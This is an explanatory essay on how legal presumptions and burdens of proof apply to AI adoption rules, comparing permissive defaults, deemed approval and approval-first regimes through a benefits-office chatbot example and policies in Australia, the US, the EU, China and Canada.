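# Presumptions for and against AI adoption, and who bears the burden of justification

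## What does it mean to presume that AI is allowed, or that it is forbidden?

Rules on artificial intelligence (AI) often have to cover systems whose effects nobody yet knows. Lawmakers and managers can write such rules in two basic ways. Under a permissive default, people may use or release an AI system unless someone records a reason against it. Under an approval-first rule, nobody may use or release it until someone with authority approves it. The two differ in who carries the burden of justification, which is the duty to give adequate reasons and to lose the case if one gives none. Lawyers and theorists of argument developed the vocabulary for such rules long before AI existed.

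Suppose a public office pays disability benefits, and claims arrive faster than its clerks can read them. The head of the claims team wants a chatbot to read each new claim and put it in an urgent or ordinary queue. People in trouble get their money sooner if the chatbot sorts well, but if it sorts badly, someone who cannot pay the rent waits for weeks behind people who can.

### Presumptions

A presumption is a rule about what to treat as settled until someone shows otherwise. Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, trace most modern accounts back to Richard Whately's *Elements of Rhetoric*, which first covered the topic in its third edition (1830). Whately described a presumption as a "pre-occupation of the ground", a position that stands until someone brings a sufficient reason against it, and he insisted that it is not a probability. Courts presume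 a prisoner innocent by requiring the accusers to prove the charge. They don't have to release the prisoner or believe that most prisoners are innocent. In the same way, a rule can allow the chatbot by default, or require approval first, without implying anything about how well it will sort claims.

In everyday speech, people also say "presumably" when they mean "probably". Aguiló Regla (2023), in *Presumptions, Legal Argumentation, and Defeasibility*, separates the two senses by using "it is presumable" for an inference that someone draws from facts and "it must be presumed" for what a legal norm lays down. A manager who has seen ten chatbots work may find it presumable that the eleventh will, while a legislature can order officials to presume that it will, whatever they have seen.

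The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit defined the idea more strictly in "On Presumption" (1983). In her definition, P is the fact that triggers the presumption and Q is what is presumed. *Legal Argumentation Constitutional Interpretation and Presumption of Constitutionality* (2006) reproduces her rule that, given P, a person shall "proceed as if q were true" unless or until there is enough reason to believe the opposite. Ullmann-Margalit called this exception the rebuttal clause. In the benefits office, P is the team's request. Q is "the chatbot is fit to sort claims" under a permissive default and "the chatbot is unfit" under an approval-first rule. Either way, the office acts on Q without having established it.

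Practical presumptions are for people who have to act before they can find out what is true. Bodlović (2021), in *On the Differences Between Practical and Cognitive Presumptions*, gives the example of Anne, who is about to leave the house when the forecast puts the chance of rain at 50%. She presumes rain and takes an umbrella. The forecast supports rain and no rain equally, but her choice is justified because getting soaked is worse than carrying an umbrella she doesn't need. Ullmann-Margalit argued more generally that the need to decide does not show which way to decide, and that whoever picks a direction must justify it separately, on epistemic, moral or procedural grounds.

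Both sides of the AI debate can find a presumption in Whately. He held that there is a presumption in favour of every existing institution, because change is not a good in itself and those who want it should show cause. Clerks sort the claims today, so the team must make the case for the chatbot. But Whately also held that every restriction is in itself an evil, so anyone defending one, such as a ban on chatbots, must prove it necessary. Godden and Walton fairly complain that he offers only common sense for deciding which of two opposed presumptions wins. They also report an older objection from the logician Alfred Sidgwick, who argued in *Fallacies* (1884) that such rules bind people only where some authority is competent to make them. Telling an opponent in a public debate about AI that "the burden is on you" therefore settles very little. When a statute or an office's own policy assigns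 the burden, it does settle cases, and the people who wrote it have to defend their choice of who bears it.

### Burdens of proof and standards of proof

"Burden of proof" can mean either the burden of production, which is the duty to bring forward some evidence, or the burden of persuasion, which is the risk of losing if the evidence leaves the question open. The difference decided two benefits claims in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). Andrew Ondecko, who had mined coal for 31 years, claimed for black lung disease, and Michael Santoro's widow claimed for his death after an injury at work. In each case the judge who heard the claim found the evidence on the two sides equally strong and awarded benefits under a Labor Department rule that claimants win ties. The Supreme Court held that federal law puts the burden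 of persuasion on whoever seeks an award, so claimants lose ties. Neither award stood, although the evidence had not changed.

The two burdens need not fall on the same person. *§ 4.05 Key Points*, an American legal summary, gives the example of self-defence. In some jurisdictions the accused must first produce evidence of self-defence, and the prosecution must then persuade the court that it was not self-defence. A rule for the benefits office could work the same way. A claimants' group would have to produce some evidence that the chatbot misplaces urgent claims, and the team would then have to persuade a reviewer that the chatbot is still fit for use. Godden and Walton think presumptions normally work this way, with the challenger carrying only a burden of production. On their account, defeating a presumption reopens the question without proving the opposite.

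The standard of proof is a separate matter: it is how strong the evidence must be to overturn the presumption. Civil courts mostly ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, and criminal courts ask for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Ross (2024), in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, explains the difference as a trade-off between mistakes, since a stricter standard convicts fewer innocent people but frees more guilty ones. For AI, the mistakes are approving a harmful product and refusing a good one. Gardiner, in *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence*, collects the rough figures that lawyers attach to the standards: above 50% for the ordinary civil standard, 65 to 75% for "clear and convincing evidence", and 90 to 95% for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

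Gardiner also shows why a percentage may not be enough. Suppose that 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and the camera footage does not show which one held back. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet convicting any one of them on that figure alone seems wrong, because none of the evidence is about that prisoner in particular. Either side in the benefits office can make a similar mistake by relying on statistics about chatbots in general, such as "most chatbots misread some forms" or "most offices are happy with theirs". A reviewer may reasonably want evidence about this chatbot and these claims.

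### Four features of any rule

We can use these terms to classify any rule on AI by four features. The first and most basic is whether the chatbot runs or stays off if nobody acts. The second is who must give reasons, the team that wants the chatbot or the people who object to it. The third is how strong the reasons must be. The fourth is who reviews them, which could be the team's own manager, a separate authority, a court, or no one.

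The features vary independently, so the labels "permissive" and "approval-first" are only a rough guide to how much AI use a rule allows. A permissive default that lets any supervisor stop the chatbot by writing "staff are uneasy", with no appeal, could easily block more tools than an approval-first rule whose approver signs every form by the end of the day. It matters a lot whether objectors must leave a recorded reason, meaning a written ground for refusing or restricting AI that others can review. If a supervisor has to write down that the chatbot sent four urgent claims to the ordinary queue last week, someone else can check those claims.

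Deemed approval, in which permission arises automatically if the authority does not object in time, lies between the extremes. The US drug law of 1938 worked this way. Suppose the benefits office must file its plan and wait 60 days. Until the deadline it cannot proceed, just as under an approval-first rule, but afterward it may go ahead if the authority has not objected. The office therefore has to file, while the burden of finding a fault in the plan falls on the authority. Small drafting choices can move such a rule toward either extreme. If the authority may restart the 60 days whenever it requests more data, the rule is close to approval-first. If a one-page form starts the clock and the authority has two staff for a thousand forms, the rule is nearly a permissive default.

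### The same request under different rules

There are three cases, depending on what evidence the team has. In the good case, the team has tried the chatbot on 2,000 old claims, and it chose the same queue as experienced clerks almost every time. In the bad case, the chatbot sent one in ten urgent claims to the ordinary queue during the trial. In the third case, nobody has run a trial.

| Evidence | Permissive default | Deemed approval | Approval-first rule |
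|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Runs at once | Runs by the deadline at the latest | Runs when the authority approves it |
| Bad | Runs until someone records the result as a reason against it | Stays off if the authority objects in time | Stays off |
| Absent | Runs | Runs after the deadline unless the authority objects | Stays off |

If everyone does their job, the three rules produce the same result as each other when the evidence is good or bad, apart from delay. The lasting disagreement is in the bottom row. But people don't always do their jobs. A bad chatbot can then keep running under a permissive default if the only people who have seen the trial want to keep it, while a good one can sit unused under an approval-first rule if the approver never opens the file.

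A presumption decides the outcome when there is no evidence or when the evidence is close to evenly balanced, and the standard of proof determines how close. Let *p* be the reviewer's confidence that the chatbot is fit, and let both rules use the same standard *s*. Under the approval-first rule, the chatbot runs only if *p* reaches *s*. Under the permissive default, it stops only if the reviewer's confidence that it is unfit, 1 − *p*, reaches *s*. The two rules therefore give different results whenever *p* is between 1 − *s* and *s*. Under the ordinary civil standard, where *s* is just above 50%, this happens only at or very near a tie. With *s* at 70%, about the level of clear and convincing evidence, it happens when *p* is between 30% and 70%. With *s* at 95%, the range is 5% to 95%, so under a strict standard the presumption does much more than break ties.

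### Who pays to find out

Someone has to pay to gather evidence, such as a trial on 2,000 claims, and the presumption strongly affects who does. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, model a lawsuit in which both sides know what the evidence contains and either can pay to present it. The side with the burden of production presents the evidence only when it is favourable to that side. The other side never presents it, because it wins without spending anything if the evidence is in its favour, and would only hurt its own case by presenting evidence that is not.

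The cheapest place for the burden then follows from two quantities, how likely each side is to be right and what it would cost that side to show it. Carried over to the chatbot, putting the burden on the team is cheaper when

*q* × (team's cost) < (1 − *q*) × (objectors' cost),

where *q* is the probability that the chatbot is fit. Suppose *q* is 80%. The team can run a trial on its own files for $5,000, while a claimants' group without access to the files would have to spend $50,000. The expected cost is $4,000 with the burden on the team and $10,000 with the burden on the group, so the team should carry it even though the chatbot is probably fine. If the group could run the trial for $5,000 too, its figure would drop to $1,000 and the answer would reverse.

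Hay and Spier's model includes only the cost of evidence and leaves out the harm that a wrong decision does. They also assume that both sides already know how the evidence will come out. Nobody knows that about an untested chatbot, so whoever carries the burden must pay for a trial before learning whether it helps. Under a permissive default, the most likely outcome may be that nobody pays for one. Whately observed that people who have the presumption on their side feel no need to look for reasons until an opponent turns up. Likewise, an office that is allowed to run its chatbot without asking has little reason to test it before the first complaint.

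Hay and Spier point out that even when a court sees no evidence, it need not treat the two sides as equally likely to be right. If a defendant could easily have produced conclusive proof of innocence and did not, the court can count that against the defendant. A reviewer could reason the same way about a vendor that has the means to test its chatbot on benefit claims but offers no results.

### Adopting, selling and releasing

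People arguing about "allowing AI" often overlook that it involves three separate decisions, each of which can have its own presumption. In the case of the benefits office's chatbot, a developer decided to release a general-purpose model, perhaps a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability yet reached). The vendor decided to sell a chatbot built on that model, and the office decides whether to adopt it. A country could let the developer and the vendor proceed freely but require the office to get approval, or do the reverse.

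Different people hold the evidence at each stage. Only the office has its claim files, so a chatbot approved for sale may still be unable to handle that office's forms and claimants. The company can test the chatbot for the use it advertises. The developer can examine the model before anyone else has it, but the model has no single use to test for, so an official asked to approve its release would first have to ask which uses it should be safe for.

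The decisions also differ in how easily they can be reversed, which matters because a permissive default relies on stopping a system after someone finds a fault. The head of the claims team can quickly switch the chatbot off and have clerks re-sort the queue, though that does not undo the weeks a claimant has already waited. A company that has sold a system to a hundred offices has to reach all of them to stop its use. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall the copies others have downloaded, even for a good reason.

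## Where is AI use presumed allowed, and what must a refusal show?

In August 2025 the Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), which represents technology companies, urged the state of Victoria to adopt an "AI First" policy for its public service. Under AIIA's *AI First* (2025), agencies would have to "actively consider AI solutions" when they plan projects and buy technology. *AI Use Recommended as Default for Victorian Public Service* (Ilanbey, 2025), published in the Australian Financial Review, described a tougher rule, under which public servants would have to use AI as a first choice and justify themselves if they did not.

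### Considering AI and having to use it

Under AIIA's rule, the head of the claims team in the benefits office could keep the clerks after considering a chatbot and noting that in the project plan, without having to explain the decision. Under the rule in the newspaper, the head could keep the clerks only by giving an adequate reason, so the burden of justification would fall on the person who declines to use AI. An ordinary permissive default demands less than either rule, because it lets the team use the chatbot or ignore it.

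A duty to consider AI and a duty to use AI or justify not using it differ most when nobody has run a trial. The first lets the office wait for evidence. Under the second, the outcome depends on whether "nobody has tested this on our claims" counts as a justification. If it does, the rule does little to make the office adopt untested tools. If it doesn't, the office must either use the chatbot untested or pay for a trial to justify refusing it.

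AIIA's model was the "Cloud First" policies of the 2010s, which pushed governments to rent computing over the internet instead of running their own servers. Some of these policies made the cloud the default, while others only required governments to consider it first. By AIIA's account, the US government told agencies in 2010–11 to prioritise cloud services "unless an alternative could demonstrate superior value or security". Victoria's draft strategy promised only to evaluate cloud services first, though a later roadmap allowed spending on the state's own servers only where officials judged the cloud unsuitable. AIIA also calls its proposal "AI-by-Default", so the newspaper's reading was understandable.

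One weakness of the cloud comparison is that AI may change the results of the work itself. An official choosing between two places to run the same software can compare them on price and security, but a decision about AI must also account for its mistakes and who suffers from them. AIIA's answer is to start with low-risk pilots, but one of its examples is "service triage", which in the benefits office decides who waits for rent money.

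Victoria has adopted neither version. Participants in an October 2025 workshop held by the government and AIIA wanted faster procurement, but also ethics officers inside agencies and a central body to review systems before deployment, according to AIIA's *Victorian Government AI Workshop* (2025). That December, in the Victorian Government's *Focusing the public sector on what matters most*, ministers promised an AI Centre of Excellence to drive adoption. The government's AI Mission Statement (Victorian Government, 2026) commits it to wider use and to "review and assurance mechanisms", but imposes no duty to use AI or to explain not using it. Staff have taken up some tools without such a duty. About 1,000 people tried the government's chatbot, VicGov Chat, in 2025, and around 80% of users said it saved them time. Departments can now choose to use it.

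In Australia, the paperwork still falls mainly on those who use AI. *Use of enterprise Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (OVIC, 2026), from the state's information commissioner, sets minimum expectations for organisations that use generative AI and requires nothing of an office that declines such tools. Federal agencies must keep a register of their AI uses and assess the impact of those that the federal policy covers, according to the Australian Computer Society (ACS, 2025).

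Victoria does have a legal tool that could produce the tougher rule. Under the state's Public Administration Act, a body that departs from guidelines issued to it must send written reasons to the head of the premier's department, according to the Department of Premier and Cabinet's *Authorisation and amendments* (2026). If the government issued "use AI first" as such a guideline, every agency that kept using clerks instead of AI would have to send the department head its reasons in writing.

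### The American federal memo

US agencies have faced a stronger push to use AI since April 2025, when Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sent them memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It ordered agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that hold AI back and told each one to name a chief AI officer to champion its plans. Frazier (2025), in *New White House AI Policies Introduce Government by AI*, concluded that the administration had established "a default of using AI". Frazier is right about the direction of the pressure, but the memo does not require an official who turns down a tool to explain why. Even an agency that uses no AI need only post a written determination that it does not and does not expect to.

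Agencies must give reasons when they use AI for serious decisions. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety. The memo lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including many uses in policing, medical diagnosis, federal employment and benefits. This presumption has a rebuttal clause of the kind Ullmann-Margalit described. An official can take a use out of the category by documenting for the chief AI officer why it does not meet the definition. A federal office with the benefits chatbot might write that the chatbot only orders the queue and that a clerk decides every claim.

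If the use stays in the category, the agency must test the system before deployment and complete an impact assessment. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators, arrange human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate and collect feedback. The chief AI officer may waive any of these requirements after finding in writing that the requirement would increase risk overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them.

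Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these safeguards, and they are supposed to stop any high-impact use that lacks them, whereas ordinary uses can run unless someone objects. The deadline had some effect, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Labor Department told FedScoop that it had paused or ended every use that fell short, and the Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment. Other agencies reclassified some uses. The Energy Department, for example, relabeled two deployed Microsoft Copilot products as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security were among those that had posted no update. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to identify people from photographs.

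Federal agencies listed 710 uses of AI in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The 2025 total was 69% higher than the 2024 total, which implies roughly 2,100 uses in 2024. The list therefore grew by about 1,400 uses in the year before M-25-21 and by about 1,500 in the year it was issued, so any effect of the memo's push for adoption is hard to see in the totals. Some of the growth also came from changes in reporting rules, and nearly 60% of the uses whose stage is known were still pilots or not yet deployed.

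Agencies classed 445 of the 2025 uses as high-impact. Entries for more than 85% of those already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards, though Veterans Affairs has since filled in the fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. An agency may have run a test without recording it, but nobody outside the agency can review that test.

### Defaults in law, defence and business

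Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) puts the burden of justification on government. The state may restrict the lawful private use of computing resources only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This is a demanding test that courts can apply to limits on AI. The act protects private users from state restrictions, but it doesn't give government agencies, such as benefits offices, a reason to adopt AI.

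India's 2025 national AI guidelines include a much weaker preference, favouring responsible innovation over cautionary restraint when other things are equal. A regulator with good evidence on either side can ignore this tie-breaker, and it doesn't require anyone to record anything.

South Korean lawmakers considered putting "permit first, regulate later" into the country's main AI statute. Civil society groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected that people would be exposed to harmful systems before any safeguard applied to them. Lawmakers dropped the clause before passing the act in December 2024. The objection is strongest where harm is hard to undo or hard to trace to a system, because "later" then arrives after someone has lost a job or a benefit and must work out why. (The wider doctrine behind such clauses, permissionless innovation, belongs with the debate over precaution.)

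M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems, where the pressure to adopt is greater. The US defence department's AI strategy of January 2026 treats slow internal processes as barriers and sets up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Anyone who wants to keep an internal safeguard may then have to defend it to people whose job is to remove obstacles. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported a further push in June, when the president told agencies to move faster on AI and to guard frontier models against foreign adversaries.

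The closest match to the newspaper's version of AI First is a policy at the online commerce company Shopify. In April 2025 its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told teams to show why AI could not do a job before asking to hire someone for it, and he made AI use part of performance reviews. A private firm can fairly risk its own budget this way, and it can drop the rule quickly if work suffers, but a benefits office would be risking its claimants' time.

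| Rule | Who must give a reason | For what | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI First, as AIIA proposed it | Nobody | Agencies need only consider AI | Not specified |
| AI First, as the press described it | The public servant | Not using AI | Not specified |
| M-25-21, ordinary uses | Nobody | – | – |
| M-25-21, presumed high-impact uses | The agency | Leaving the category or waiving a safeguard | Chief AI officer, with reporting to OMB |
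| Montana's act | The government | Restricting lawful computing | Courts |
| Shopify's rule | The team | Hiring a person | Managers who approve hiring |

### What makes a recorded reason a check

A recorded reason can easily become a stock phrase. Brookings matched federal AI uses across two years and found that 175 uses agencies had flagged under the previous administration's rules kept a high-impact label in 2025, while 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement. In more than half of the downgrades, agencies said the output was not "the principal basis" for a decision. That may well be true in each case, and it is close to the memo's own test. But within Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed such uses from the high-impact category while Customs and Border Protection kept them in.

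If an agency writes only "not the principal basis", a reviewer has nothing to examine. The agency could instead record what its staff do with the output and how often they decide against it, which a reviewer could compare with the case files. A reviewer also has nothing to examine when a manager refuses to use AI because it "is not accurate enough" but doesn't name any misplaced claims.

Reasons that cover a whole class of tools have a similar defect. In August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). Yet pre-employment screening is on M-25-21's list. An agency that only cites this advice will have a reason on file, but it won't have examined how its own tool affects applicants.

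Who reviews the reasons also matters. Chief AI officers receive the determinations and grant the waivers, and a White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk described their new role as "change agents and AI advocates". An advocate can still review carefully, but an officer whose success depends on adoption has a motive to accept weak reasons for dropping a safeguard. If a use-or-justify rule sent refusals to the same officer, that officer would have a motive to reject good reasons for not using AI. Frazier expected the value of the safeguards to depend on how often agencies get waivers. Waivers have been rare so far, and FedScoop found one at the Energy Department for a use that the department did not even class as high-impact. Reclassifying a use as not high-impact avoids all the requirements at once and needs no annual renewal, so counting waivers would miss much of the way agencies avoid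 the safeguards.

Publication makes up for some of this. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but reporters could see from the agency's inventory that nobody had completed the independent review. Outsiders can do much less if the underlying material is gone. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record, although relying on the output in a decision may. Agencies may also destroy some intermediate records once the next version exists. A claimants' group trying to show that a chatbot misplaced urgent claims would need the chatbot's original sorting, so an office should keep that sorting if it wants its permissive default to be open to challenge.

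Finally, a reason for refusing AI should expire unless someone confirms that it still holds. M-25-21 requires yearly recertification of waivers, and refusals need it at least as much. If a manager rejected a chatbot in 2024 because it misread forms, newer models may no longer have that fault.

### Excess caution and silence

Supporters of these defaults argue that officials are too cautious because a bad adoption is more visible than a bad refusal. If the head of a claims team adopts a chatbot that loses urgent claims, the failure may reach the newspapers, but nobody finds out if the head rejects one that would have paid people a week sooner, because claimants don't know they could have been paid earlier. A duty to explain refusals makes officials bear some of the consequences of that second mistake. There is some evidence for this view. Federal technologists who had successfully expanded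 pilots told Brookings how much it helped to have a supervisor who gave them room to experiment, and directives from both the Biden and Trump White Houses had given them official backing. Brookings warns that without such support, even talented staff may fall back on conventional methods.

This evidence supports backing people who want to try AI more than it supports requiring everyone else to justify not using it. A supervisor can protect an experiment without asking other teams to explain why they aren't running one, and people used VicGov Chat without any such requirement. Brookings also found causes of slow adoption other than timid officials, such as rigid budgets and a shortage of technical staff. Requiring an office to explain why it hasn't run a trial won't help if it can't hire anyone to run one.

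The case against presuming AI use is that it can discourage the people who see problems first from reporting them. The clerk who re-sorts the queue each morning may be the first to notice that the chatbot misreads claims written in poor English. If AI is the expected choice, that clerk has to write an objection to something the head of the office has publicly backed, perhaps without access to the data that would prove it. If AI use also counts in performance reviews, as at Shopify, keeping quiet is safer. This argument rests on incentives and is hard to test, because an inventory doesn't include objections that nobody wrote down. Still, use-or-justify rules have a real flaw, which is that they can hide the doubts of people who go along with AI while making refusals visible.

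An office can reduce that risk without giving every doubter a veto. Under M-25-21, the independent reviewer's concerns go into the impact assessment even if they persuade no one, and the official who accepts the risk must receive them before signing. The benefits office could let clerks record their concerns in the same way and send them to someone outside the claims team. It could also accept "untested on our claims" as enough reason to wait for a fixed period while the team that wants the chatbot runs the trial.

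## Where is AI use forbidden until someone approves it?

Few governments forbid all AI until someone approves it. Most rules that require approval first cover a list of uses, such as recognising faces or deciding who gets a benefit, and leave other AI to ordinary law. The rules differ in who gives approval. In the European Union (EU), which has some of the most detailed rules, the company that made the system usually approves it.

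### What the EU's AI Act forbids

The AI Act (2024) sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, sets conditions for "high-risk" systems, asks for disclosure from the makers of some others, such as chatbots, and places essentially no duties on the rest. (General-purpose models have separate rules.)

A ban is stricter than an approval-first rule, because nobody can apply for permission. The European Union's first AI bans have applied since February 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two more from 2 December 2026. They cover AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. No company may sell a system built for either purpose. A company may still sell an ordinary image generator. If users could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with it, the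 company must have reasonable and adequate safeguards, but it doesn't have to show them to anyone before launch.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can count as high-risk. It can be a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. Or its use can appear in Annex III, a list covering eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, policing and public benefits.

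The maker of a high-risk system, whom the act calls the provider, must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and provide for human oversight, according to the legal summary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure. The chatbot in the benefits office is a borderline case because Annex III covers AI that evaluates eligibility for benefits, while the chatbot only decides whose claim a clerk reads first.

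### Who approves a high-risk system

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider needs a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the act's requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider does this check itself, without an outside body, in seven of the eight areas on the list. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and verifies its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale.

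Biometric systems are the exception, because their providers may need a certificate from a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a public authority. Under the European Commission's *Annex 7*, this body examines the documentation and gives a reasoned decision. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public regulator does the assessment instead. Manufacturers of products that contain high-risk AI follow the procedure in their own sector's law. Where that law lets them assess themselves, the Omnibus confirms that they may continue to do so if they apply recognised standards that cover all the AI requirements.

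For a hiring tool, the provider carries the burden of justification and also decides whether it has met that burden. Public authorities can ask for the documents later and order the tool off the market. This is weaker than approval by someone else, but it differs from a permissive default because the provider cannot honestly complete the file for an untested tool, so somebody has to pay for tests before the first sale. The main danger is that a provider will interpret poor results generously.

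European standards bodies are writing technical standards for the act that make the provider's task easier, because a provider that follows them gets a "presumption of conformity". In Ullmann-Margalit's terms, P is "the provider followed the standard" and Q is "the system meets the requirements", and an authority that doubts Q has to show why. Following the standards therefore reverses the act's initial presumption against the system, so a lot depends on who writes them. The writers can specify how to measure a chatbot's error rate, but engineers have no special authority to decide how many urgent claims may end up in the wrong queue, because that depends on what society owes claimants.

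### How a provider takes a system off the list

A system with a use listed in Annex III is not always high-risk. Under certain conditions, Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person who then makes the assessment. The provider decides whether the exemption applies and doesn't have to wait for an authority to agree. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, the provider must document its assessment before the sale, register the system in an EU database and hand over the assessment if a national authority asks for it.

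The exemption is never available for systems that profile people. A chatbot that judges urgency from a claimant's health and finances is probably profiling, so the benefits chatbot could be ineligible even if its vendor argues that sorting a queue is a narrow procedural task.

Bertolini et al. compare the classification question to the riddle of the Sphinx, since a provider has to work through a list, an exemption and an exception to the exemption. The Commission's guidelines on classification were due by 2 February 2026, but it did not publish drafts until 19 May, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, so a provider that relies on them could still lose in court.

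As under the American memo M-25-21, the party that would have to do the extra work decides whether it is necessary, and its written reason is the main check. The Omnibus weakened that check. Providers must still write the full assessment and register the system, but lawmakers deleted two items from the registration form, including the short summary of why the system is not high-risk. A claimants' group can still look up which condition a vendor relied on, but it now needs an authority to ask the vendor why it thought the condition applied.

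### The dates now in force

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most uses listed in Annex III, but the standards and the national authorities that would enforce the act were not ready in time. The European Union therefore postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, a company can sell a hiring tool in the EU without a conformity assessment, although data protection and discrimination law still apply.

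Systems on the market before the deadline are exempt from the new duties unless their makers significantly change the design. One unit is enough to qualify, so a vendor that lawfully sells a single copy of its hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same model afterwards without an assessment. This gives companies a reason to release before the deadline and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make the tool safer. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities, so if the benefits chatbot is high-risk, the office and its vendor would have to comply by then.

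### Filing in China

China requires companies to file many generative AI services with the state before offering them to the public. Under interim measures from 2023, this applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which is broad enough to cover most public chatbots. To file, a company submits a security assessment covering the training data, the model's answers and the company's safeguards, and the Cyberspace Administration of China reviews it. A company that uses generative AI only for its own work does not have to file.

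China's AI registry is legally a filing system, in which a company tells the state what it is doing and the state keeps a record, whereas a licence requires the state's approval. This difference has largely disappeared in practice, according to Loesel (2026) in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*. Loesel reports that the registry and safety reviews began as a light requirement that companies met after launch, but regulators then started to withhold approval until they were satisfied that a model was safe and in line with "core socialist values".

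Loesel, who works for an American think tank and opposes government review of AI models before release, concludes that any such checkpoint will inevitably become a political tool. Evidence from China alone is weak evidence that this is inevitable, especially since the Chinese government controlled what people could publish long before generative AI existed and would probably have used any filing rule for the same purpose.

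The Chinese case is better evidence for a narrower point about what happens when a regulator doesn't respond. Under deemed approval, the product is eventually approved. If the regulator can instead leave an application undecided, its silence works as a refusal, and the company has no decision to appeal.

### Canadian departments and American schools

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments, not private companies. A department that wants software to make or support decisions about people must first complete a questionnaire, called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the results. The score places the system on one of four levels, based on how serious and how reversible its effects are. When the Treasury Board issued the directive in 2019, systems on the two lowest levels needed no special approval. Systems on the third level needed approval from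 the department's most senior official, and those on the fourth needed approval from the Treasury Board.

This puts the most scrutiny where a mistake would do the most lasting damage. But the department answers the questionnaire about its own system, and a low score lets it skip the approval, so it has a motive to understate the risk, just as an American agency has a motive to reclassify a use. Publishing the answers helps, because a claimants' group that reads "delays have little effect on applicants" can reply with the case of someone who lost a home because of a delay.

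Education Week reported in September 2026 that New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, had announced bans on student use of generative AI that month. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Neither district based its ban on tests of individual products, so a tutor that makes pupils work through a problem starts under the same rule as a chatbot that writes their essays.

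A ban on a whole category is easy to administer because the district doesn't have to examine hundreds of products that change every few months. But vendors have little reason to run good trials if a good result won't get their product into classrooms. Calling the ban a "moratorium" suggests that a decision will follow, but someone will have to gather the evidence for it, and pupils who are barred from using the tools can't provide it.

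### Presuming high-risk AI unlawful

The strictest of these proposals, Malgieri and Pasquale's *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), would presume high-risk AI unlawful until its provider justifies it to a public authority. To get a licence, the provider would have to show that the system meets requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. In an earlier paper, *From Transparency to Justification*, they suggested that a regulator such as a data protection agency could decide.

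They distinguish justifying a system from explaining it. An explanation describes how the system reached a result. A justification needs a norm, such as a rule against discrimination, and proof that the system complies with it. A vendor could explain that its chatbot ranks claims by the number of medical terms in them, and the explanation would make it obvious that the ranking is unfair to people who write plainly.

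Malgieri and Pasquale base their legal argument on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which makes whoever processes personal data responsible for demonstrating compliance. They read this as a rebuttable presumption that automated decisions are illegal. That reading goes further than current practice because, as they acknowledge, the GDPR does not require companies to get permission before they start risky processing.

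Licences would depend on the purpose. In one example, researchers found that people who searched the web for Parkinson's disease had distinctive tremors in their mouse movements. A regulator could license doctors to use this for early diagnosis and refuse anyone who wanted to use it to discriminate. A permissive default handles such a case badly, because someone who loses a job offer over a mouse tremor will probably never find out why.

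Malgieri and Pasquale also argue that stopping a system after its release itself does harm. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika and then ChatGPT, which distressed some users who had come to depend on them. Requiring approval first would have avoided that distress, but it would also have kept the chatbots from everyone who benefited from them in the meantime. The example therefore supports requiring approval first only if the review is reasonably quick or the system is likely to fail it.

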